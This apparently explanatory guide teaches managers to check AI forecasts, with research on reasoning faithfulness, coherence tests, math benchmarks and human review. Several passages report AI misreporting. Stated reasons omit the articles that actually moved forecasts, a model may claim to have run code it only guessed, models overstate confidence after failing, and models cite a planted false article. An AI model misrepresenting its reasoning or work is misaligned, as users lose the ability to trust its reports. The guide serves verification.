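In one experiment, researchers removed a single news article from the prompt and compared the new forecast and reasoning with the old. They did this 1,303 times across 354 questions. In 460 cases the stated probability moved by more than 5 points, and in 107 of those (23%) the reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance. Each comparison used only three answers per version, so some of the 107 shifts may be random variation. Even so, the size of the shift in the forecast correlated only weakly (0.22) with the change in the reasoning.

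Researchers also inserted one misleading article into each of 489 questions. The model accepted the article and cited it in 81% of cases, mentioned it but resisted it in 15%, and accepted it without mentioning it in 2.5%. So a user who checks every cited source would usually find the planted article, but would be less likely to notice a genuine article that changed the forecast without being mentioned in the model's reasons.

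The researchers then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while working), to estimate the chance that the model's answer was right. The probe had a calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the probabilities the model stated. When the model stated a 93% chance of being right, it was right only 70% of the time. But the probe was no better than the stated probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, so for this model, adjusting the stated probabilities to fit past results might achieve much of the same improvement. On a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, the probe was both better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

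The probe also indicated what had influenced a forecast better than the written reasons did. Across both experiments, its reading moved in the same direction as the forecast in 84% of cases. In the 107 cases where the reasoning had stayed the same, the reading and the forecast moved in the same direction 79% of the time.

The researchers also made a 32-billion-parameter version of the model answer without reasoning first. It gave its usual answer on 67% of the questions and stated almost the same confidence. Reasoning raised its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. Much of the written argument therefore seems to support an answer that the model would have given anyway. Stronger models may differ, since all eight that Metaculus tested made better forecasts with more reasoning.

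The contents of the prompt mattered far more. The 8-billion-parameter model was right 86% to 94% of the time when the retrieved articles mentioned the correct answer, and about 30% of the time when they did not.

People using a commercial chatbot can't use probes, which require access to the model's internal activations. They can only read the stated reasons, which are better treated as claims to check than as proof of what produced the number. They should ask for every source the system retrieved, including those it does not cite. If the decision matters enough, they can also repeat the researchers' first experiment by supplying the articles themselves, leaving out one at a time and averaging several answers. This measures each article's influence directly, without relying on the stated reasons.

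### The order of checks

Few people have time to check every statement in a forecast. The manager can stop checking once a check moves the forecast across her threshold and she is confident of the result.

1. Start with the facts that move the forecast most. For the manager, this means any claim that changed the odds by a factor of 1.9 or more, followed by smaller claims that could do so together. Here the outage comes first, and a remark about last year's mild winter can probably wait.

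2. Open the original source. For an outage, that is the operator's notice or the regulator's record, not an article about it. The source has to exist, and it has to support the exact claim. Denning gives the example of a lawyer who must check that the cases in a summary are real, but a real case can still say something else. Asking the model again in a new conversation is no substitute. If it names a different refinery the second time, the claim is suspect, but a model can also repeat the same false claim every time.

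3. Check the date. The outage may have happened two winters ago, or the refinery may have reopened since. The date printed on a page isn't always reliable. In the archive that Lu and Zhang used, articles from 2024 and 2025 carried dates from 1995 to 2029, so the researchers relied on the day the crawler had collected each one.

4. Find out whether the sources are independent. If three articles repeat one agency report, they are one piece of evidence. Starting from 21%, a single report that triples the odds gives 45%. Three independent reports of that strength would multiply the odds by 27 and give 88%, so a system that counts copies as confirmations can be far too confident.

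5. Compare the forecast with the exact resolution rule. The manager's rule compares January's average diesel price with October's, but the system may have answered a looser question, such as whether prices would rise at some point in the winter. Even a genuine outage might push up wholesale prices in November and be over by January. In that case every fact behind the 45% could be true, and the number would still belong to a different question.

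## Checking answers that follow from the data

Some forecast questions can be answered from known data with very little forecasting. Suppose a company sold 1,150 machines between January and November, and signed orders guarantee at least 60 more sales in December. It will sell at least 1,210 this year, so the probability that it will sell more than 1,200 is 100%. Any lower forecast is an error of deduction, but the error adds little to the Brier score. An answer of 90% scores 0.01, which would look excellent in a table of results.

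The answer is certain only if the premises are true, so they need the same checks as the refinery outage. If customers can cancel their orders, or if the company has already counted some of the 60 in November's figure, the answer is no longer certain.

More often, the data settles only part of a question. If the signed orders guarantee 40 machines, the total is 1,190, and the company needs at least 11 more sales from orders not yet signed to pass 1,200. If such orders added at least 11 sales in nine of the past ten Decembers, about 90% is a sensible forecast. A model that starts from how often the company sells more than 1,200 machines in a year is using the wrong base rate.

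Data already available can narrow the fuel manager's question in the same way. Her rule requires a rise of at least 10% from October to January, so if diesel averaged 1.60 a litre in October, the threshold is 1.76. If the price has already reached 1.72 when she asks, it needs to rise only another 2.3%, and the frequency of 10% rises in past winters is no longer the right starting point.

Denning claims that language models cannot reliably reach the truth even when it follows from the available data. If so, a model might get even the sales question wrong.

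### What the best models can prove

Denning doesn't name a model or give a failure rate for his example of adding fractions. The complaint was once easy to support. No AI system could reliably solve problems that combine elementary mathematics with common sense when Davis reviewed them in *Mathematics, Word Problems, Common Sense, and Artificial Intelligence*.

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier, up from a best score of about 5% in July 2025.

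First Proof (2026), a project run by mathematicians, provides a stricter test. Its third batch, in October, consisted of ten research problems with known proofs of at most 12 pages. Nobody had published the proofs, so no model could have learned them in training (First Proof, *Third Batch Benchmark*, 2026). Each system had one attempt per problem and no human help, and about 30 experts graded the anonymous answers. GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems for a total of $36. ProofCouncil, which combines Astra with models from Anthropic and Google, solved nine for $1,888.

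The models improved rapidly over the year, although the problems differed each time. In the first round, in February, public models confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. By June, Howlett (2026) reported four or five correct answers from ChatGPT-5.5 Pro in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

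It would be very surprising if a model that can prove such results could not add a third and a quarter. Denning's example is out of date for the best models, though it may still describe weaker ones. The October test included a system built on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, and every answer it submitted contained major errors. A user therefore can't take comfort from these results unless she knows which model she is using.

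Denning also acknowledged that combining language models with logic machines might eventually solve the problem, and developers now combine them. *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, in Communications of the ACM, describes Google's AlphaProof, which writes proofs in the formal language Lean so that a computer can check them. The checker rejects each faulty proof, and the model tries again until one passes.

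### Right once and right every time

Denning wrote "reliably", and a list of impressive successes doesn't show how often a model fails. In October 2026 OpenAI released claimed solutions or partial solutions to 372 open mathematics problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that the model had attempted about 4,000, so it claimed some success on roughly 9%. OpenAI had already withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave Astra a fixed list of 68 open problems and a budget of $300 for each, and it solved 3%. No person had solved these problems either, so such rates aren't evidence that the models are weak at elementary logic.

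A model that rarely makes a mistake on any one step can still often get a long calculation wrong. Suppose it gets each step right 99% of the time, and errors at different steps are independent. The chance that it gets all 50 steps of a calculation right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%.

| Steps | Each step right 99% of the time | Each step right 99.9% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
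| 50 | 61% | 95% |
| 200 | 13% | 82% |

To get 99% of its 50-step calculations right, the model could make only about one error in 5,000 steps. Real errors are not fully independent, and if they cluster in a few bad runs, more runs will be free of errors than the table suggests. A model that checks and corrects its work will also do better. Even so, the sales question takes two steps and a cash-flow forecast may take 200, so a correct answer to the sales question is weak evidence that the forecast will be right.

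Dividing a long calculation into parts helps more than repeating it. If each run is right 61% of the time, at least two of three independent runs will be right about 66% of the time. If the user splits the 50 steps into ten equal parts, each part will be right 95% of the time, and checking each subtotal before going on will show her which part contains an error.

Models can also make mistakes in logic that most people would find easy. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) tested a language model on 128 prediction markets in which exactly one option can win, such as a market on who will win an election. The model had to list every logically possible combination of results for each market. In each combination, one option is true and the rest are false. Of the 124 answers in a usable format, 81% met all the conditions. The rule behind the lists is very simple, although the model was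 an older one and some of the lists were presumably long.

A wrong deduction can look as confident as a right one, as happened with the ten proofs in February. First Proof's October test penalised wrong answers to encourage systems to leave a problem blank when they had no solution. Anthropic's system withheld some answers, but the Kimi K3 system still submitted wrong ones.

The *Communications of the ACM* article reports that changing the order of items in a question can change a model's answer, sometimes to one that is wildly wrong. In the article, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati says that models can't guarantee correctness without outside tools. The article predates the systems of 2026, but a user can easily check the sales question for this problem by giving the December orders before the eleven-month total, which should leave the answer at 100%.

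### When a sentence fixes the forecast

In business forecasts, the decisive fact is often in the text accompanying the figures. In *Context is Key*, Williams, Ashok and colleagues (2024) tested whether forecasters can use such text. They wrote 71 tasks by hand, mostly with real data on subjects such as electricity, traffic, unemployment and cash withdrawals. Each task pairs a series of past numbers with text that a forecaster needs to continue the series correctly.

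In one task, the numbers are past withdrawals from a cash machine, and the text says that nobody will be able to use it during a certain period, so withdrawals in that period must be zero whatever the earlier pattern. In another, the text says that the series measures solar power, so output at night must be zero. Other texts only narrow the range of possible answers, for instance by saying that the weather will increase demand for electricity. Human reviewers judged the text relevant in 95% of the cases they examined.

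The scoring method extends the Brier score to numerical forecasts. For every possible threshold, it takes the squared difference between the forecast probability that the value will fall below the threshold and what happened, then adds these up. Williams and colleagues combine three parts:

score = α × (½ × error in the period the text concerns + ½ × error elsewhere + 10 × penalty for impossible values).

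The factor α puts different series on a common scale. Lower scores are better. If the text concerns the whole forecast, all periods count equally. The penalty applies when a forecast breaks a limit that follows from the text, such as a maximum value.

| Forecaster | All tasks | Tasks with causal information |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B, with text | 0.159 | 0.398 |
| GPT-4o, with text | 0.274 | 0.858 |
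| Chronos-Large, numbers only | 0.326 | 0.460 |
| ARIMA, numbers only | 0.475 | 0.440 |

The text reduced Llama's error by 67%. Without it, the model would have scored about 0.48, roughly the same as ARIMA, so its advantage came from the text.

GPT-4o ranked slightly better than Llama on the average task but had a much worse average score, because it occasionally made enormous errors. Williams and colleagues call a forecast a significant failure if it misses by at least five times the range of the true values, and they cap its score at 5. Even with this cap, a model that scores 0.10 on 98 tasks and 5 on the other two averages about 0.20, twice its usual error. One of GPT-4o's failures was on a task whose text used scientific notation, such as 3 × 10⁴ for 30,000. For a business, a forecaster that is usually excellent but sometimes wrong by a factor of ten may be worse than one that is always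 mediocre. A simple limit based on past sales can catch such errors before anyone acts on them. If the company has never sold more than 200 machines in a month, the limit should rule out a forecast of 2,000 for December.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and much smaller models have since matched it. *TSFM Meets LLM* (2026) reports that a model with 4 billion parameters did so after extra training on other forecasting data, but only when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. *Beyond Naïve Prompting* (2025) found that its prompting strategies also helped the newer large models GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

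All these tests give the model the decisive sentence. *Dr-CiK* (2026) tested an AI agent that had to find the evidence itself. The right text improved forecasts substantially, but the evidence the agent gathered produced only part of that improvement. If the company's sales director has the signed orders, she should paste them into the prompt rather than rely on a search to find equivalent evidence.

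### Coherence checks

Most questions have answers that nobody can deduce in advance. Logic still limits which forecasts are consistent with each other, so a user can test a set of them for coherence before any outcome is known. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) defines ten such checks. The table applies five of them to the fuel question and shows a set of answers that fails each one.

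| Check | Rule | Answers that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Opposites | The two probabilities add up to 100% | Price rises: 60%. Price does not rise: 50% |
| Two events together | The pair is no more likely than either event alone | Refinery closes: 20%. It closes and the price rises: 25% |
| Conditional | P(closure) × P(rise if closure) = P(both) | Closure: 20%. Rise if closure: 75%. Both: 8%, where 15% is right |
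| Nested deadlines | A later deadline is at least as likely as an earlier one | Price reaches 1.76 by January: 40%. By March: 35% |
| Weighted average | The overall chance is the average over the possible cases | Closure: 20%. Rise if closure: 75%. Rise otherwise: 30%. Rise overall: 45%, where 39% is right |

In the first example, the manager would lose money if she treated the model's probabilities as fair prices for bets that pay 1 and bought both bets. She would pay 0.60 for a bet that the price will rise and 0.50 for a bet that it won't, or 1.10 in total. Exactly one bet pays out, so she would get back 1 and lose 0.10 whether or not the price rises. If the two probabilities had added up to 90%, she would lose by selling both bets, because she would collect 0.90 and pay out 1.

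Philosophers and economists call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities avoids every sure loss exactly when it is coherent. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use this theorem to measure incoherence. They treat a model's probabilities as prices and calculate the largest profit a bettor could guarantee against the model per unit of total stake. In the fuel example, the bettor stakes half a unit against each answer and makes 0.05 for certain. That profit is also the distance to the nearest coherent forecast, which lowers each probability by 5 points, from 60% and 50% to 55% and 45%.

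The same method finds contradictions among more than two answers. In one case, a model assigned a probability of 40.00% to a small fall in a share price, 38.33% to a small rise, and 81.67% to either one, but the first two add up to 78.33%. A bettor who buys a third of a unit of each of the first two bets and sells a third of a unit of the last at these prices makes 0.0111 regardless of the share price.

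Paleka and colleagues use a measure that gives more weight to contradictions near 0% and 100%. Answers of 50% for an event and 60% for its opposite miss the required total of 100% by 10 points, and so do answers of 89% and 1%. But 1% for the opposite implies 99% for the event, or odds of 99 to 1, whereas 89% means odds of about 8 to 1. Their formula therefore rates the contradiction between 89% and 1% as nearly six times as serious. They count a check as failed if the contradiction is at least as serious as the one between 50% and 60%.

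By that standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the check on opposites for more than half the pairs. It failed the check on two events together about a quarter of the time. On conditional questions, already a known weakness, it failed 41% of the time on one set of questions and 66% on another.

Newer models do better in some settings. *Telling the Future* (2026) observes that forecasting agents now understand that probabilities add up to 100% but sometimes still apply probability incorrectly. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* found that most models in the Prophet Arena test did very well on mutually exclusive outcomes and logical chains within a single event.

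Contradictions are more common when a model answers each question separately, such as when users ask in different conversations. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 a search tool and asked it related questions one at a time. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite should have totaled 100%, but the average squared error in the total was 0.047, which corresponds to a miss of about 22 percentage points. In another of their examples, a candidate's chance of winning an election by at least 1% can't be lower than the chance of winning by at least 5%, but a system that researches each question separately has no step that enforces this.

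Adding detail to a prompt can make a model's answers less coherent. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models 14 related questions about the next day's share price, each question in a separate session. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase incoherence tenfold. A news headline about the company and instructions on how to make the forecast also increased it, while a summary of past returns reduced it.

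### Whether incoherent systems are less accurate

A user can check forecasts for contradictions without waiting for outcomes, and the evidence partly supports using this check to compare systems' accuracy. Across the 15 models, Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 between coherence and accuracy, so the more coherent models were usually the more accurate ones. But the models differed far more in coherence than in accuracy. The largest guaranteed profit was about 100 times the smallest, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216.

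Paleka and colleagues correlated several measures of incoherence with Brier scores on two sets of questions, one from forecasting platforms and one they generated from news articles. A positive correlation means that less coherent forecasters were less accurate.

| Check | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Two events together | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Opposites | 0.60 | −0.36 |
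| Weighted average | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check predicted accuracy well on both question sets. The check on opposites is the easiest for a user to run, but on the news questions, forecasters that did better on it tended to be less accurate. Part of the correlation between the checks and accuracy arises because better models are better at most things. Error rates on MMLU, a test of general knowledge rather than forecasting, correlated with Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the correlations for the combined checks. Paleka and colleagues also tested only a small group of forecasters from 2024.

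These correlations compare whole systems, so they can help the manager choose between two services but not judge a single forecast.

Coherent forecasts can be badly wrong. A model that gives a 45% chance of a price rise and a 55% chance of no rise passes the check on opposites, even if prices rise in only 25% of such cases. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes several of the ten checks. In an extreme example from Andrews and Sarkar, a forecaster is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%. These forecasts are perfectly coherent but would be ruinous to follow.

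The sales question shows that a check is most useful when it includes the facts that the answer should follow from. If a model gives an 80% chance that the year's sales exceed 1,200 and a 20% chance that they don't, its answers are coherent but wrong. The user can expose the contradiction by also asking for the chance that December sales reach at least 60, if the model answers 100%. December sales of 60 would take the year's total above 1,200, so exceeding 1,200 must be at least as likely as selling 60 or more in December.

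Removing a contradiction improves accuracy only a little. Suppose a program replaces 60% for a price rise and 50% for no rise with the nearest coherent pair, 55% and 45%. The average Brier score of the two answers falls from 0.205 to 0.2025 if the price rises, and from 0.305 to 0.3025 if it doesn't. The average improves by 0.0025 either way, but if the price rises, the answer to the manager's question gets worse, falling from 60% to 55%.

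Larger tests show the same limit. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that corrected its own contradictions, but its accuracy didn't reliably improve. Yuan and colleagues compared several corrections on 1,587 ForecastBench questions.

| Correction to the GPT-5.1 forecasts | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of the total-of-100% rules |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest coherent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
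| Another language model, without special training | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| A model trained to read the reasoning behind each forecast | −9.3% | −86% |

The untrained model removed every contradiction but made the forecasts less accurate. The trained model did best because it had the written reasoning behind the forecasts. When Yuan and colleagues withheld that reasoning, the improvement fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. A mathematical correction doesn't use this reasoning, so it splits the disagreement without any information about which answer was wrong.

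### Recalculating, running code and asking again

The best way to check the answer to the sales question is to add up the figures by hand or in a spreadsheet, which takes a minute and removes any doubt about the model's arithmetic. This doesn't catch a mistake in how the user sets up the sum, such as using calendar years when the company's financial year ends in March. The user can recalculate only the steps she knows about, so she should ask the model for its inputs and subtotals as well as its percentage.

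For longer calculations, she can ask the model to write a program and run it. The computer then carries out every step exactly, so the 50-step problem largely disappears. She should check that the model really ran the program, because it can also guess the output without running it.

The program may still answer the wrong question. Suppose the signed orders guarantee 50 machines, which brings the total to exactly 1,200. That does not exceed 1,200, so a yes isn't certain yet. A program that tests for "at least 1,200" will report a certain yes. With 60 orders, the same program gives the right answer, so that input doesn't reveal the fault. The user can find it by trying inputs close to the limit, such as 49, 50 and 51. Only 51 should produce a certain yes.

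Mathematicians have the same difficulty with computer-checked proofs. After OpenAI announced ten results from Astra in the summer, SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that a mathematician still had to confirm that each formal statement matches the open problem. Of the 372 results released in October, 42% came with a complete Lean certificate, but according to Leech and colleagues, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems.

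When there is no sum to recalculate, as with the fuel price, the manager can ask the question in several forms. In separate conversations, she asks for the chance of a rise, the chance of no rise, and the chance of a rise by a later deadline. This can expose an unstable answer, but not an error that affects every form of the question. If the model finds the same false report of an outage in every conversation, its answers will still agree.

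She also has to allow for random variation between runs. Murphy measured an average spread of 9.4 points for one model. With that spread, the total of two single answers varies by about 13 points, so a total of 110% is not unusual. Averaging ten answers to each form reduces that variation to only about 4 points, and 110% is then fairly good evidence of a real contradiction.

A contradiction matters most when the two answers fall on opposite sides of her 30% threshold. Suppose the averages are 45% for a rise and 80% for no rise. The second implies a 20% chance of a rise, so she should fix the price according to the first answer but not the second. Averaging the two chances of a rise gives 32.5%, just above her threshold, but she has no good reason to trust that figure. She would do better to read the reasoning behind both sets of answers, look for a fact that appears in only one of them, such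 as the refinery outage, and check it.

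## Deciding how much human review a forecast needs

The manager could keep reviewing the 45% forecast for days. She could phone the refinery, run the system again, ask a colleague, and settle on her own number. Some of this would probably improve her decision, but some could make it worse. Across many kinds of task, people do better with an AI's help than without it, but on average the combination does worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever is better.

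"Review" can mean checking a fact behind the forecast (such as the refinery outage), adjusting the number (replacing 45% with another probability), or making the decision (whether to fix the price). The manager may be much better at one of these than at another. She can phone the refinery to check on the outage, but she may be no better than the system at predicting how outages affect diesel prices. Most experiments measure only people's final answers, so they don't show which kind of review helped or did harm.

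### People forecasting with an assistant

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes a November 2023 experiment in which 991 people, each with a chatbot to consult, forecast six quantities, such as the dollar's exchange rate against the rouble, about five weeks ahead. One group used GPT-4 Turbo instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Another used the same model instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group used an older, weaker model that gave no forecasts.

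| Assistant | Average error | Average error without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, told to forecast well | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, told to forecast badly | 0.64 | 0.47 |

The deliberately poor assistant reduced the error by 28% and the good one by 24%, a difference that could easily be chance. One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, distorted the comparison. Many people may have confused this figure with the price of a bitcoin, and the poor assistant's users came closer because their forecasts were far higher. Without that question, the good assistant reduced the error by 41% and the poor one by 29%. This comparison is probably fairer, but the researchers made it only after seeing the data.

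Bad advice could still cancel most of the benefit. When the researchers asked the poor assistant directly how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe by sea, its answer was 471% too high. Its users did hardly better than the control group on that question (an error of 0.68 against 0.71), while the good assistant's users halved the error.

Everyone in the experiment had a chatbot, so it can't show how much an assistant improves on unaided forecasting. It also dates from a time when people usually forecast better than models. Schoenegger and colleagues warn that the value of human involvement may be temporary, as it was in chess. From about 1994 to 2004, a human partner could help a chess computer win, but computers then became much stronger than people.

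### Adding a weaker judgement to a stronger one

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026), a draft paper, tested newer models on 30 technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter. Models and people read the same anonymous summaries, each about 500 words long, and predicted which projects would raise the most. Each model compared every pair of projects twice, once in each order. The 346 managers in the study each made some of the same comparisons. Three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30 projects on paper, while being filmed and without using any technology.

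The ranking from the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.74 with the money raised, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance. The investors' correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.45, and the managers' combined ranking had a correlation of 0.19. With only 30 projects, the gap between the best model and the best investor is not quite statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.063).

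When the researchers averaged the best model's ranking with the best investor's, the correlation fell to 0.67. This shows what can happen when a company gives a weaker judgement equal weight. It did not test how well a person reviews a forecast, because the investor never saw the model's ranking.

A short calculation explains the fall. If two standardised sets of scores have correlations a and b with the outcome, and r with each other, their average has a correlation of

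(a + b) / √(2(1 + r)).

The investors' rankings correlated with the top models' rankings at roughly 0.2 to 0.58. At r = 0.58, the formula gives 0.67, which matches the result, and the best weight for the investor would have been only about 4%. At r = 0.2, it gives 0.77, which is better than the model alone. Adding a weaker forecaster to a stronger one can therefore improve accuracy, but only if their forecasts differ enough.

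Alur and colleagues found that the Bridgewater system was slightly less accurate than the market on 1,610 prediction-market questions, but it was still useful because combining its forecasts with the market's was more accurate than using the market's alone.

People and language models tend to make similar errors. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) found positive correlations between human and model errors on forecasting and social-science questions. Asking the model to focus on factors others might have missed reduced the correlations but did not consistently remove them.

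This matters most to someone who doesn't know exactly how good the model is. Byun and Wilder prove, for normally distributed errors, that she can find a way of using the model that is certain to improve her average accuracy only if

γ < δ × s.

Here γ is the largest covariance she considers possible between her errors and the model's, δ is the smallest she considers possible between the model's forecasts and the truth, and s is the share of the variance in her own estimates that is error. If δ is 0.5 and s is 40%, γ has to be below 0.2. If her errors are unrelated to the model's, γ is zero and any δ above zero is enough. The more their errors overlap, the better the model must be, or the worse she must be, before she can count on a gain.

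Overall accuracy is also an imperfect guide to who should review a decision. In the Kickstarter test, the best investor ranked the whole list of projects better than the managers did. But the investor's five favourites raised only 50% as much as the five most successful projects, while the managers' five favourites raised 85% as much.

### What the larger syntheses add

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers generative AI and included 1,955 results from 420 papers as of 26 October. Both measure differences in standard deviations, and a positive number means people working with AI did better than the alternative.

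| People with AI, compared with | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If results follow a bell curve, a difference of −0.35 means that a randomly chosen result from the human and AI together beats one from the better of the two alone about 40% of the time. The −0.35 estimate comes from the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without outliers. AI agents found and read the papers for the 2026 synthesis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

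The experiments differ so much that the manager can't predict the effect of her own review from either average. The conditions under which combining people and AI worked are more useful to her. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), the 2024 analysis found that collaboration helped more when people were initially better than the AI, while human involvement often reduced performance when the AI was better. Performance losses were common in decision tasks. In 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though they caution that other features of those experiments may explain the difference.

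Dividing the work makes sense for the fuel forecast. Telling the Future notes that forecasting agents can't always open web pages that people can read, particularly pages that depend on JavaScript. If the refinery operator posts its outage notices on such a page, the manager can add a fact in five minutes that ten more runs of the system might not find. She has no comparable advantage in judging whether a forecast of 45% should be 40%.

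### Accepting too much and overriding too much

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, is hard to measure when the output is usually right, because accepting it is then sensible. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, avoided this problem by choosing questions on which the AI's advice was nearly always wrong. In five experiments, 3,132 people faced questions about small visual details in films and could always decline to answer.

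In one experiment, people declined to answer 44% of the time without AI and 3% of the time when they could ask for the AI's answer. In another experiment, confidence rose from 30 without AI to 76 with it, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

Paying people for accuracy helped a little. When people gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, those with AI asked for its advice slightly less often and got 17% right, compared with 33% for those without AI. In a further experiment, the researchers reminded people of the payments before every question. Those with AI declined to answer 8% of the time, up from 2% without payments, while those without AI declined 41% of the time. The results were much the same when the advice appeared without anyone asking for it.

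These reminders were the closest thing to a warning in the experiments. No experiment tested a notice such as "AI can make mistakes", so the results don't show whether the usual line under a chat window makes people check. The experiments also measured whether people followed advice, not whether they would open a source. Because they used film trivia and bad advice, they can't show how often users of a good forecasting system go wrong, but they show how readily people accept a fluent answer when they know little about the subject.

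More time and expertise don't reliably solve the problem either. Marcoccia and colleagues cite experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026) in which people who consulted an AI that gave wrong answers became less accurate and more confident, whether or not they were under time pressure. Csaszar and colleagues cite work by Kanis and co-authors (2026), who found that language models don't necessarily improve people's predictions about strategic decisions, particularly when time is short. *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) reports that financial analysts' forecasts became less accurate after they adopted AI. The researchers examined limits on attention, such as the number of firms an analyst covers, as one possible cause.

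Schoenegger and colleagues found no significant difference in how much their language-model assistants helped more and less skilled forecasters, though the researchers judged skill from a very short test. The three Kickstarter investors had similar training but very different results. A company that wants an expert reviewer should therefore look at the person's scored forecasts as well as their job title.

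Reviewing only the forecasts that a model labels as uncertain looks risky, even though it could save time, because models can be overconfident when they are wrong. Axios' *AI is overconfident even when wrong, says report* describes tests of this by Trent Cash and Daniel Oppenheimer of Carnegie Mellon University. In a drawing game, Google's Gemini predicted that it would recognise about 10 of 20 sketches, recognised fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated that it had recognised about 14. The tests used older models, and newer ones may estimate their own accuracy better, but a user shouldn't assume so without testing it.

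The opposite error is to override a forecast that is better than one's own. Suppose the manager finds nothing wrong with the outage report but lowers the forecast from 45% to 25% because it feels too high, and so doesn't fix the price. If 45% was right, this costs her 15,000 on average, because she accepts an expected loss of 45,000 to save 30,000. If the real chance was 21.4%, the figure without the outage, her override saves 8,600 on average. Such overrides save money overall only if she is right more than about 64% of the time. A vague feeling that the number is too high is unlikely to be that reliable, but an operator's notice that the refinery is running normally may well be.

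### What a check is worth

The manager can estimate how much to spend on a check before she makes it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the outage report is false. The chance of a price rise is 45% with the outage and 21.4% without it, so she puts the overall chance at about 40%. That is above the 30% at which protection pays for itself, so without checking she would fix the price.

If a check shows that the outage report is false, she keeps the 30,000 and accepts an average loss of 21,400, which saves 8,600. If the check confirms the outage, she fixes the price as planned and saves nothing. Since there is a 20% chance of the saving, the check is worth up to 0.2 × 8,600, or about 1,700. That easily justifies an hour on the phone, but not a consultant's report for 3,000.

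The calculation assumes that the check settles the question, that she gets the answer before she has to decide, that she acts on it, and that she cares about average cost. The result depends heavily on how likely the report is to be false.

| Chance that the report is false | What she would do without a check | Most that a check is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Fix the price | 430 |
| 20% | Fix the price | 1,700 |
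| 40% | Fix the price | 3,400 |
| 64% | Either, at almost the same cost | 5,400 |
| 80% | Not fix the price | 3,000 |
| 95% | Not fix the price | 750 |

In the last two rows, she distrusts the report enough that she wouldn't pay without checking it. The check is valuable there because it may show that the outage is real, in which case fixing the price saves 15,000. Checking is worth most when she has no clear preference between the two choices.

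Few checks are perfect. One that catches only 80% of false reports but never rejects a true one is worth about 1,400. If it also rejects 10% of true reports, its value drops to about 170, because true reports are four times as common here as false ones and each one she wrongly rejects costs her 15,000. A careless check, such as rejecting a report because a quick web search found no outage, can therefore be worse than no check once she counts the time it takes.

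**Larger stakes.** If every amount in the fuel decision were ten times as large, the perfect check would be worth about 17,000. But higher stakes make a check more valuable only if its result could change the decision. Suppose the system had given 90%. If the outage were false, the odds would fall from 9 to 3 and the probability to 75%, so she would fix the price either way. The check would be worth nothing for this decision, even with millions at stake. It would also be worth nothing at 45% if a price rise would cost the company 200,000 instead of 100,000. Protection would then pay for itself at 15%, and she would buy it even if the outage were false.

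A check is worth more when she can't undo the decision. Suppose the supplier let her cancel the fixed price within a week for 2,000, and she expected to know by then whether the outage was real. Paying too early would cost her 2,000 instead of 8,600, so checking today would be worth only 400. But if a loss of 100,000 could bankrupt the company, the average costs understate the harm of dismissing a real outage, so she should demand stronger evidence before she gives up the protection.

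If the company has 40 depots that each face the same choice because of the same outage, one phone call is worth up to about 69,000. If it makes 40 decisions based on 40 different reports, each report needs its own check. She can also use the results to estimate how often the system's reports are false. If only 2% are false, checking one is worth about 170, and she may prefer to check a random sample. But she shouldn't settle on 2% too soon, because one false report in 50 checks is still compatible with a true rate of about 10%, at which each check is worth about 860.

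### A rule for review and a record to test it

The manager should check a fact if correcting it could change her decision and the check costs less than she can expect it to save. She can stop checking when no plausible correction would change her decision.

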